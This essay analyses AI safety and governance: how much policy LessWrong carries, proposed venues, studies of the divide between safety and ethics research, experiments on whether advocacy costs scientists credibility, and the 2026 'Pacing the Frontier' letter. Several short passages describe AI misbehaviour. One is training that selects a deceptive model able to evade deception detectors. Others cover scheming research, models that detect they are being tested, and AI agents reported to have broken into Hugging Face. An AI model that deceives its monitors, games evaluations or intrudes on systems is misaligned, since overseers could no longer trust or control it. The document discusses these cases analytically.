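The users seem to have objected to irrelevance more than to forecasting, so their scores are weak evidence that they wanted a purely technical site. The question about forecasting was about work with no special relevance to alignment, and technical ideas with no relevance to alignment got the same score. Users also gave 4.1 to informal discussion of why people pursue one research agenda instead of another, which often depends on how much time is left and what companies will do.

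None of the eight categories covered policy or governance, so the survey can't show how much of that content users would have accepted. The respondents had also signed up early for a site about alignment, and governance researchers might have ranked the categories differently.

### How much governance does LessWrong carry?

In April 2025 the opening post of *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* expressed surprise that LessWrong "still barely addresses governance and outreach". It cited MIRI's move from alignment research to public communication and the argument that people could gradually lose control of the economy and the state even if AI systems were aligned. It also mentioned the campaign group ControlAI, which had written to British MPs and peers without an introduction, met 60 of them and persuaded 20 to sign a statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

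Another participant thought the premise was wrong and made a spreadsheet to test it. He reviewed submissions with LessWrong's "AI" tag and judged that 34 per cent were about governance or clearly relevant to it, and that a further 12 per cent might be. Someone else reviewed the same list and put the share at 12 to 15 per cent.

They disagreed about what to count. The first included every post with some relevance to policy, even when policy wasn't its main subject. The second went by the titles and included only four posts, plus one possible case. They differed, for example, on a post by a blogger whose AI news round-ups almost always discuss policy, which a reader couldn't have known from the title alone.

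The broader count better shows whether alignment researchers come across policy on LessWrong, since they can read about a proposed law in a news round-up. The narrower count is more useful to someone who has drafted a law and wants to know whether people on the site will discuss it at length. The sample was small. If four posts make up 12 per cent of the list, the list had only about 33 posts, and reclassifying one changes the result by about three percentage points. The percentages also apply only to posts about AI, whereas the first participant guessed that governance, by his own broad standard, made up 10 to 20 per cent of all posts on the site.

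LessWrong may have fewer policy posts than the field's interest in policy would suggest, because some policy discussion takes place elsewhere. One participant noticed that several prominent policy writers, including Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, were publishing newsletters on Substack without copying them to LessWrong. Another explanation was that many capable people had already moved into governance and had little use for a good reputation on LessWrong. If so, technical readers on the site miss some of the better policy writing.

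### Should policy have its own forum?

Some participants thought policy discussion would do better elsewhere. Policy specialists may dislike LessWrong's style, and opponents could use the specialists' comments against them. One participant argued that the site's norms require people to say what they believe even when the social consequences are bad, whereas politics requires some deception, or at least silence about inconvenient facts. Discussing a political strategy in public would also reveal it to the people it was meant to influence.

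Others doubted that good politics requires deception, and had an example in ControlAI's meetings, where a blunt approach seemed to work. The point about style holds even if they are right, because an honest civil servant may still not want to speculate about her minister's motives on a public website.

The main worry about a separate forum was that it would lose technical scrutiny. One participant questioned the value of policy that didn't reflect the technical reality of what it regulated. They feared that policy people, who mostly lack technical training, would misjudge the main problems and have nobody to correct them. They also asked whether technical people would comment there to keep the forum's members accountable.

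The same thread contains a good example of the scrutiny they were worried about losing. One participant argued that if developers could make AI systems incapable of deception, the political problem would become much easier too. People could then ask a system whether humanity would go extinct if they set it free, and they would easily agree not to deploy it if it had to answer yes.

Another participant replied with a story in which the detectors work at first and sound the alarm constantly. But the company is in a race and gives safety perhaps 1 to 10 per cent of its resources. It tries various training methods and keeps the ones that trigger fewer alarms. The model still tends to deceive, but the company has in effect selected one that its detectors can't catch. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had seen something similar when they penalised a model for its written plans to cheat.

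Raising this objection requires knowing something about how training works and guessing what a hurried company would do. A forum of policy specialists might have missed the first part, and a forum of engineers might have left out the second. This is only one exchange, so it doesn't show that mixed discussion usually works this well.

A policy forum could copy the arrangement between LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. It would have its own front page, moderators and reputation scores, but its posts would also appear where technical readers would see them. Policy specialists could then write in a style that suited them and still get outside criticism. This wouldn't help anyone afraid of hostile readers, since the posts would still be public.

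### A journal for alignment

The Forum's founders preferred a website to a journal in 2018, but other alignment researchers have since started a journal, partly because online work receives uneven attention. *An alignment journal features and policies*, a post about the plans, says that online publication is very fast and that a few papers attract deep scrutiny, but that anything except the most popular work often gets no deep expert review. Academic institutions treat such review as informal, so experts usually get no reward for doing it. This matters for mixed work too, because a paper on chip inspections could be popular with people who don't know whether the inspections would work.

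The first announcement, *An alignment journal coming soon*, proposed to pay reviewers and credit them by name. Reviewers would also write their own abstract for each paper. The Alignment Journal launched in 2026 with eight senior editors. It began by inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Its editors ask whether a paper is correct, whether it adds to the understanding of intelligent systems, and whether it would be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. They want claims that would still matter without any particular model or dataset, such as a theorem or a precise conceptual argument.

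The Alignment Journal is currently unlikely to review papers on the governance, ethics or social effects of AI, although it may consider them later. Its topics follow its editors' expertise, and only one editor lists AI governance among his research interests, so it makes sense for the journal to leave most governance papers to people who can judge them. If a weak governance paper passed review because its referees knew only mathematics, it would mislead readers more than an unreviewed blog post, since they would trust it more.

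Even so, the boundary is hard to draw by subject. The journal welcomes game theory, moral philosophy and social choice theory, which studies ways of combining different people's preferences. A proof that one method of combining ratings ignores minorities would fit, but a paper on who should choose the raters probably wouldn't. The 2013 model of AI teams racing one another could count as game theory or as governance. One reader of the first announcement wondered about the journal's name, suggesting its scope was closer to theoretical AI safety than to alignment.

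The reviewers' abstracts may matter more for governance than the list of topics. A lawyer who can't follow a proof about an AI system could read what an independent expert thinks it establishes, including whether the authors withheld code needed to reproduce a result. She could then use the finding without joining the technical discussion. If the abstracts are good, alignment researchers could publish separately and still be useful to people in governance. The journal is too new for anyone to know whether the abstracts will be good.

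Journals and conferences already present a different picture of the field from the forums. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them into eight groups. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, which can make a model misclassify inputs. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", includes work on whether agents let people correct them. The review left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and it used search terms such as "robust", which favours ordinary engineering. A government adviser could therefore miss the problems that many alignment researchers worry about most by reading only the journals, or miss decades of work on reliability by reading only the forums.

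### Measuring separation between safety and ethics

Two large studies measured how far researchers in AI safety and AI ethics worry about related problems without working together. AI ethics here means research on topics such as bias, fairness and accountability. The findings apply to alignment and governance only by analogy, because governance researchers work in both fields.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 using lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then had a language model discard the irrelevant matches. Of the 6,442 papers left, only 9.5 per cent contained keywords from both lists.

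They then looked at who had co-written papers, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. If researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to field, the figure would have been about 50 per cent, because the two groups are similar in size.

The 83.1 per cent figure may overstate the divide between safety and ethics because of how it treats authors who work in both. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51 per cent had keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' collaborations stayed within their field. For every 100 collaborations between the fields, that means about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. Collaborations within a field then make up 491 out of 591, or 83.1 per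 cent, which leaves no room for a third group. So the calculation seems either to leave out the authors with keywords from both fields or to assign each of them to one field. If it leaves them out, the figure ignores the half of the network most likely to connect the two fields.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the two fields depend on a few researchers to connect them. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors appeared in 58.0 per cent of these chains. When they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random but left the co-authorships unchanged, the share was still 52.9 per cent. Most of this concentration therefore arises because some researchers have a great many co-authors, and has little to do with safety and ethics.

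Roytburg and Miller's best evidence of a real gap is more modest. Only 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher were within five co-authorship steps of each other, against 21.5 per cent when the labels were shuffled. Co-authorship links also don't capture people who read and use each other's work without writing together. The data are harder still to apply to governance, because Roytburg and Miller drew on literature about regulation when they compiled the ethics keywords. A paper on AI law by an alignment researcher could therefore look like ethics or like a bridge between the fields.

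### What the papers discuss

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied how AI ethics and AI safety papers discuss each other's field, rather than who wrote them. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety, including unreviewed papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how seriously it engaged with the other field and one for how far it brought the two fields' concerns together. They sorted the papers into four categories by whether each score was high (3 or 4) or low. The percentages exclude 19 papers whose full text was unavailable.

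| Category | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Overall, 95.4 per cent of the papers fell under disengagement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe this category as a deliberate refusal to engage, but any paper with two low scores is placed in it. An engineer who trains a vision system to handle blurred photographs may have no reason to discuss racial discrimination or a machine takeover. About a fifth of the disengaged papers dealt with that kind of robustness.

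The scoring was also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, including all those the model had first placed in the three rare categories. Their agreement with the model was 0.48 on engagement and 0.38 on integration, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found the reasons convincing, which raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62. The later figures aren't an independent check, because they had seen the model's answers by then. A better check would probably still find that most papers ignore the other field, but it might change the sizes of the small categories.

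The papers' topics are better evidence of quality than the headline figure. Many of the 59 bridging papers were about moral reasoning or teaching a system what people prefer, topics roughly three times as common there as among the disengaged papers. None dealt with robustness. Public oversight came up in 13 of the 38 bridging papers from safety, but in only one of the 21 from ethics. Researchers in the two fields mostly meet when they ask whose values a system should follow and who should supervise it, and they do the engineering separately.

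Some of the separation seems to make research worse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give the example of evaluation. Eriksson and colleagues, on the ethics side, complain that many benchmarks don't clearly define what they claim to measure. Levinstein and Herrmann, on the safety side, note that a tool meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true may only be detecting whether the sentence contains a negation. These are versions of the same problem, and with a shared account of what tests can establish, researchers in each field wouldn't have to work it out alone. Governance researchers would also benefit, because a regulator who requires a test needs to know whether it measures the right thing.

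Fixing one problem can also cause another that specialists in the first don't look for. Weidinger and colleagues noted that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models had biased the models' predictions against marginalised groups. A team that measured only toxicity would have reported a success. In cases like this, a reviewer from the other field can improve the research by suggesting another measurement, even if they aren't a better engineer than the researchers.

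### Shared assumptions

A mixed venue is less useful if its readers differ in expertise but agree about everything else. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They looked at its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other.

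They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a group that reads *Superintelligence*, finds online forums about the future of AI, and decides to work on its risks. Later she builds language models at a technology company and reads safety research on the same forums in her spare time. Another student could take the same path into a policy institute. If the two reviewed each other's work, they would bring different expertise, but they would have learned from the same places what counts as a serious risk and what counts as a good argument about it.

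Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* collects complaints about how insularity affects research. Some natural language processing researchers say that newcomers to interpretability ignore the mainstream literature and "reinvent" existing methods. Another group of researchers compared studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with ape-language research from about 50 years ago. They warned that a small, overlapping set of authors who already expect AI to misbehave may read too much into its behaviour. Better technical knowledge doesn't necessarily prevent this error, because people who have it may share the expectation.

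Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds a lot of AI safety research, so the criticism comes from a publication with ties to the field. But the criticism relies on examples and interviews, and neither it nor the description by Ahmed and colleagues measures how often the community makes mistakes compared with other scientists. Members of the same community can also disagree. The governance researchers whose documents Wei Dai read in 2019 assumed that safe AI could compete with unsafe AI, while many of their technical colleagues doubted it.

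Close ties also have practical advantages. Alex Altair, an independent alignment researcher, told Transformer that he has to vet strangers who apply to his team but can just message people he knows. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a wait he compared to three years in other fields. Conventional peer review has problems too. So many overworked reviewers were handing papers to ChatGPT that the International Conference on Machine Learning expanded its ethics rules to condemn the practice.

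But speed isn't the only reason researchers avoid publishing elsewhere. In 2023 David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding the usual conferences. They were busy and didn't want to publish there, they didn't know how to write the papers, and everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. The last reason is the most worrying for research quality, because researchers can't know in advance which stranger would find a mistake in their work. Adding governance specialists from the same community to an alignment forum would bring in readers who know more about law and politics, but they might not doubt the assumptions that both groups share.

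## Does taking policy positions harm the credibility of technical research?

Suppose a team of alignment researchers reports that a new model hides its mistakes from its supervisors, and the same team has campaigned for a law to delay such models. A legislator who can't check the experiment may believe the result less than if the team had no known view of the law. The team may also have biased the result, perhaps without noticing, by testing until the model looked deceptive and then stopping. These problems can occur separately, since readers may discount careful work when they know the researchers' politics and trust slanted work when they don't.

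Staying silent also carries a risk. If the people who best understand a danger never say what could be done about it, legislators may not realise they have a decision to make. An article in Scientific American gives the example of the ozone layer. Scientists spoke up for a ban on the chemicals destroying it, which helped build support for the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased them out.

The legislator has reason to discount the campaigning team's findings only when they favour its cause. Suppose she thinks the model is 50 per cent likely to be deceptive. If a neutral team would report deception in 90 per cent of cases where it exists and 10 per cent of cases where it doesn't, its report of deception raises her estimate to 90 per cent. If she thinks the campaigning team would report deception in 95 per cent of cases where it exists and 50 per cent of cases where it doesn't, the same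 report raises her estimate only to 66 per cent. But if the campaigners report that the model is honest, she can be 91 per cent sure that it is. She can stop discounting the findings that favour their cause once someone without that cause repeats the experiment.

### Experiments on scientists who take sides

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran a randomised experiment on how people react to a scientist's advocacy. The sample was 1,235 Americans, according to The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy*. Each participant read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist and one of his Facebook posts. Some posts described new evidence, others called for action in general, and others backed a specific policy.

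One of Kotcher's co-authors described the results in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. Wilson's credibility did not noticeably fall when he called for action on climate change, or even when he argued for cutting emissions from coal-fired power stations. It fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations. Most kinds of advocacy did not noticeably harm people's view of scientists in general either.

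The co-author took the nuclear result as a reason for caution about specific, unpopular policies. The experiment did not test party politics, and participants rated all of Wilson's posts as more scientific than political. Conservatives found him less credible whether or not he advocated anything. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that the climate scientist Simon Donner, in a commentary published with the study, welcomed the findings but warned scientists not to take them as a "green light" to say anything they liked.

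Party politics had a much larger effect. In October 2020, the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. The following summer, Zhang tested how this affected the journal's reputation (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023). Of the 4,260 Americans he recruited, half saw a summary of the endorsement and the other half read about *Nature*'s new visual design.

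The endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread) and their trust in its impartiality by 0.63. It raised Biden supporters' trust in its knowledge by only 0.11. Without the message about the endorsement, Trump supporters already trusted *Nature*'s knowledge 0.39 standard deviations less than Biden supporters did, and the endorsement widened that gap to 1.35.

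The endorsement also changed what people chose to read. Zhang offered participants articles from several sources on how well vaccines worked against new variants of COVID-19. About 37 per cent of Trump supporters in the control group asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with about 23 per cent of those who had read about the endorsement. Trump supporters also lost trust in American scientists in general, though much less than in *Nature*, by 0.13 standard deviations for knowledge and 0.16 for impartiality. Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of Biden or Trump.

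The loss was two to three times as large among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure *Nature* had made one. An organisation known for neutrality therefore stands to lose the most credibility by taking a partisan side.

A newer study looked at individual scientists. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, showed 1,700 Americans profiles of invented academics with political posts based on real tweets. People found politically neutral scientists the most credible, and the penalty grew with the strength of the posts:

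| Scientist's posts | Loss of credibility compared with a neutral scientist | Fall in willingness to read the scientist's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | 39% | 42% |
| Moderately Republican | 9% | 8% |
| Moderately Democratic | 7% | 4.5% |
| Strongly Democratic | 11% | 10.7% |

A second sample of 2,000 Americans gave the same main results. Readers mostly marked down scientists from the other political side. Democrats, for example, rated neutral and Democratic-leaning scientists about equally.

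These results seem to contradict Kotcher's, but Wilson, the scientist in Kotcher's experiment, supported policies in his own field, whereas many of the invented academics signalled which party they supported. Still, keeping quiet about parties does not fully protect credibility. In a further experiment, Alabrese and colleagues found that merely tweeting about research on a politically charged subject reduced an economist's credibility with some readers.

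The effect of protest on scientists' credibility is harder to judge. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, gave 2,856 Americans descriptions of protests against oil and gas drilling. Some descriptions mentioned a scientist who endorsed the protest, some a scientist who joined it, and some no scientist. Scientists who joined were seen as no less credible than those who endorsed, but neither joining nor endorsing did much to increase support for the cause. As *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* points out, no participant read about a scientist who stayed out of activism, so the experiment can't show how much activism itself harms a scientist's credibility.

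### What carries over to AI researchers

All these experiments were about climate scientists, academics in general or a famous journal. Their most useful lesson for AI is probably the difference between supporting a policy and joining a side. A researcher who says companies should report dangerous incidents resembles Wilson arguing for lower emissions, while one who endorses a candidate because of her AI policy is more like *Nature* when it endorsed a candidate.

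In the US, concern about advanced AI did not clearly belong to one party in mid-2026. By one count, 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats in Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. If one party takes up the cause and the other rejects it, researchers could lose more credibility for saying the same things they said before. The economists in the experiment by Alabrese and colleagues were in that position because their subject already had a political meaning.

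Perceived motives also affect credibility. *There is not one public*, a 2026 study of scientists' credibility, cites a 2016 Pew survey in which only 23 per cent of Americans thought concern for the public's best interests influenced climate research most of the time. AI differs from climate science in that many alignment researchers work for companies that sell the systems they study, and may own shares in those companies. A reader who distrusts the companies can discount the researchers' findings even if they have never commented on policy.

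The experiments mostly measured the opinions of the general public, but alignment researchers more often need to convince officials, journalists and one another. Alabrese and colleagues also surveyed 135 journalists, who rated Republican scientists 33 per cent less credible than neutral ones. They rated Democratic scientists 5 per cent less credible, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers attribute this asymmetry to the large number of liberals among the journalists. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, notes that a scientist's peers may also come to doubt her ability to produce objective knowledge, whatever the public thinks.

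Researchers who doubt a finding can repeat the experiment if they have the model and the code, but outsiders can't repeat the tests that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The authors' reputation therefore matters most for findings from inside companies, which are also among those governments most need.

The experiments measured trust rather than accuracy, so they don't show whether researchers who advocate policies produce more biased results. Zhang guarded against bias by registering his plan before he collected data. An alignment team could do the same by publishing how many tests it will run, and what will count as deception, before it sees any results. This would limit how much the team could slant its results, whether or not it had taken a public position on policy.

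### Two reports with different boundaries

The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, reviews the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and on ways to reduce those risks. It makes no policy recommendations, so a government that opposes regulation can accept its account of the evidence without committing itself to any policy. Contributors can still take policy positions elsewhere. Bengio, for example, signed a public call in 2023 to pause the training of the most powerful models.

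The second report, Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), is closer to policy. It came out of a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, government officials, and a member of the campaign group ControlAI. The contributors present it as a complement to Bengio's report, a review of evidence that 29 governments back. The Consensus sets out what researchers should work on next.

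The Consensus describes itself as a scientific agreement and "not a policy document", and it excludes research on AI policy. Yet it groups its technical priorities into seven areas that a government ministry would recognise, such as biological and chemical security, child safety and loss of control. Under loss of control, for instance, it calls for tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and for ways for outside authorities to learn when a company's internal use of AI crosses a regulatory threshold. This grouping shows officials which research would help with their problems without recommending specific laws.

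They don't always keep to this boundary. In the summary, they write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers. That is a claim about policy, although it doesn't specify a law. It resembles the view of Stephen Casper, one of the report's lead writers, that AI safety is mainly an institutional problem. On child safety, they say the science is fairly mature and the main obstacles include standardisation and adoption. Listing only research priorities there would be misleading, because more research would not remove the main obstacles.

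The Consensus also shows that researchers can be candid about the danger without recommending laws. Its contributors write that a major biological attack using AI may be possible within months or years, and they devote a section to assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

### When organisations leave the gravest risks unnamed

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, believes that many organisations hide what worries them most. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, he argues for more advocacy and says that almost all the think tanks whose members freely discuss extinction with him obscure the subject in public.

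Segerie's most detailed example is a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten civil society organisations. Most had signed a public call for "red lines" that AI should never cross. The submission referred repeatedly to "unacceptable risks" but named none, not even cyberattacks. The organisations wanted it to start discussions with officials, and feared that officials who disagreed about one named risk would dismiss the whole submission. Segerie spent two weeks deciding whether CeSIA should sign. CeSIA instead submitted its own text, which named the risks.

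Segerie includes his own organisation, CeSIA, in the criticism. Someone had persuaded CeSIA to remove the page about risks from its website so that it would look more institutional, and Segerie now thinks this was a mistake.

He also quotes the AI entrepreneur Connor Leahy's complaint about the first "Key Update" to Bengio's report. When Bengio announced the update in October 2025, Leahy praised the effort but objected to the "complete absence (even downplay)" of superintelligence, existential risk and loss of control. His complaint was about which risks the update covered, and a report can cover those risks without recommending policies. The update was also only a short supplement to the full report from January 2025, which had a section on loss of control.

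Segerie's broadest evidence is weaker. He searched 1,534 submissions to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI governance and found "cyber" in 518 of them, but "takeover" in only one. A commenter used an AI model to read the submissions for meaning and found that 108, or 7 per cent, raised loss of control or something similar. In one of these, MIRI warned about systems whose developers cannot reliably predict, audit or correct them, in a passage that contains none of the words Segerie had searched for. Segerie then reread 64 submissions with the help of another model and judged that only about nine described a threat to humanity's survival or control of its future.

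Segerie treats this low number as a sign of self-censorship, but most of the organisations may not believe in the risk, or may work on something else. Detecting self-censorship requires knowing what people think in private. Segerie knew several of the organisations' private views, so his account of the joint submission is better evidence, though it is one case and he was a party to the disagreement.

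The defence of modest language is stronger than it may look from that case. Segerie accepts that organisations focused purely on advocacy meet a "glass ceiling" in international institutions, and that people invite CeSIA to technical and diplomatic meetings partly because it seems serious. He also thinks it can be sensible to hold back in a first meeting if an official might adopt a useful measure without believing in catastrophe. For example, someone who cares only about fraud could support a rule that companies must report serious incidents.

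But officials who adopt a recommendation without knowing the reason for it may drop it when it becomes inconvenient. For example, if they think incident reports are only about fraud, they might exempt a company's internal models, which no customer uses. A researcher worried about loss of control would want those models covered.

Organisations can divide the work, as Segerie suggests, with some keeping their standing with officials while others speak bluntly. He praises AI Safety Connect, which holds events alongside international summits and invites pessimistic researchers to address officials. Inviting these researchers to speak protects the organisation's reputation better than endorsing their claims would. This division works less well if every respectable organisation leaves the blunt speaking to others, because officials may then conclude that only outsiders believe what the blunt groups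 say.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies warned in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace such development deliberately.

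Many of the signatories lead technical work, including Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI; Anca Dragan, Google's vice-president for AI safety and alignment; and Chris Olah and Jan Leike of Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed. The number of signatories had reached 1,293 within days, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal 'real AI risk'*.

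The share of ordinary staff who signed varied widely between labs. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces an early count in which 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. These percentages are rough because the staff numbers came from LinkedIn. Employees who didn't sign did not necessarily disagree with the letter, since some may not have seen it or may have feared the consequences of signing.

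The letter's drafters faced the same choice as the organisations in Segerie's story. thezvi would have been more explicit about extinction, but he thinks that leaving it out let more people sign. He also thinks it helped that the letter was about preparing to slow down rather than slowing down at once. But the signatories did name a risk, which the joint submission had not. They could also add personal comments, some of which were much blunter. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and said that people must coordinate to survive. A cautious common text with candid individual statements seems a better compromise than a text that names no risk.

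News reports can overstate a carefully worded statement. In *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold (2026) told CNN's audience that the staff had urged the government to slow AI down. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reported more accurately that they wanted the means to do so if it became necessary. A researcher who signs a modest statement may therefore become known for supporting a stronger one.

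Some people who worked on the Singapore Consensus also signed the letter, including Dawn Song, a member of its steering committee, and Summer Yue of Meta, a contributor. The Consensus recommends research on hardware that would let companies or states prove they are keeping their commitments, which is one of the tools a deliberate slowdown would need. The same researchers could thus describe a technical problem in one document and ask a government to act in another, so a reader who disliked the request could still use the technical description.

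OpenAI and Anthropic supported the letter. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, and Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. Gold reports that Meta declined to comment and that Google did not reply immediately. The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that he now thought companies might have to pace development. The companies may therefore have supported the letter more because of the break-in than because their employees signed it.

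Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, supported the letter but warned that a badly implemented scheme could make things worse. John Schulman, another OpenAI founder, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

In September, after Amodei had called for a slowdown, President Trump and his adviser David Sacks attacked the idea. According to The Tribune's *If they can't do it, step aside*, Trump described a "sick conspiracy" against AI that pleased only China. Sacks told companies that feared their own models to slow down without asking anyone's permission, and accused them of wanting to form a cartel. He also said their motives were not purely altruistic and that METR, which tests AI agents, was too closely tied to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent.

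Other officials took the danger more seriously. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been meeting colleagues almost daily to discuss risks and possible safeguards. Some officials had privately looked into whether Sacks, a venture capitalist, could profit from blocking regulation. People on both sides judged arguments partly by who stood to gain from them.

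Sacks's reaction isn't evidence that the letter damaged its signatories' credibility, because he had already persuaded Trump in May to scrap an order for longer government reviews of AI models. His remark about METR is more relevant to technical researchers. He objected to METR's connections, and staying quiet about policy would not answer that objection. METR would have to show who pays for its work and how it handles conflicts of interest, and let people without those connections repeat its measurements.

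## How does the division affect who enters the field and what gets funded?

In 2022, by one estimate, about 300 full-time-equivalent staff worked on technical AI safety and about 100 on non-technical work such as policy research and advocacy. According to a September 2025 update of that estimate, 68 active technical organisations had 620 full-time staff and 45 non-technical ones had 489. The ratio of technical to non-technical staff fell from three to one to about five to four.

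For the 2025 count, the author used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many of their people worked on AI safety. This misses university researchers who don't use the label, as well as many Chinese groups. The list gives 10 people for Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but someone who works there put its technical staff at about 18. The non-technical figure is probably too high, because it includes 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where a member of staff guessed that only a quarter of the work concerned the governance of very advanced AI. However, Apart Research appears twice among the technical organisations, with 10 people and then with 40, which inflates the technical figure. On balance, the field is probably more technical than the five-to-four ratio suggests.

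The growth figures are less reliable than the totals. The list gives one staff number for each organisation and seems to apply it to every year since the organisation began. The estimate that technical staff grew by 21 per cent a year therefore mostly reflects when organisations started rather than how fast they hired.

An April 2026 review of hiring in the field found no reliable headcount for that year, but estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships in 2026. Most would be technical researchers, while the 15 to 20 governance fellowships would produce several hundred people. If these guesses are about right, training programmes produce four or five technical researchers for every governance specialist, although the existing workforce is close to balanced. They also produce several times more technical researchers in a year than the 2025 list had in jobs. Some fellows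 attend more than one programme and others go to universities or AI companies, but the companies' safety teams are small too. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that everyone working on safety at these companies might fit on one transatlantic flight.

Many of the technical programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. Yet the review found that organisations struggle to hire experienced researchers who can work alone and supervise beginners. Governance seems to be short of experienced political operators and people who combine technical and policy knowledge, though the review had little recent information about governance.

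### What 59 leaders wanted more of

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on extinction risk and AI safety, asked attendees where the community should direct more resources. They published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. Half of these respondents put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25 per cent or more.

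One survey question asked respondents to choose up to three of 14 kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and China-US relations. Technical AI safety research ranked tenth, and 15 per cent of respondents chose it.

The question was about changes from the present division, so respondents who wanted more money for governance would not necessarily give it most of the money. Someone who believes technical work now gets 75 per cent, and thinks it should get 60, would ask for more governance funding.

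Respondents also rated whether each risk deserved more or less effort, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). People using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship, scored 0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. An obedient AI could help a dictator as readily as it helps anyone else, so alignment in the narrow sense doesn't remove this risk. Takeover by a misaligned AI scored −0.14, a slight preference for less work that came almost entirely from respondents who expected AGI after 2032. Those who expected it sooner leaned towards more work.

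A critic pointed out that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and that this circle accounts for maybe 30 per cent of thinking about AI safety. Several widely read memos for the meeting had argued for more attention to human takeover, so the survey may have measured the memos' influence. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had decided which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. The critic also thought the question about risks was ambiguous. Some respondents may have wanted everything to grow, while others may have assumed a fixed budget and so had to mark something down.

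Another critic objected to averaging the responses, because a meeting of this size includes only a few people whose ideas others follow. People who think AGI is far off are also less likely to lead an AI safety organisation. The survey is decent evidence of what one well-connected circle wanted in early 2026, but it doesn't show what researchers in general want.

### Where training programmes draw the line

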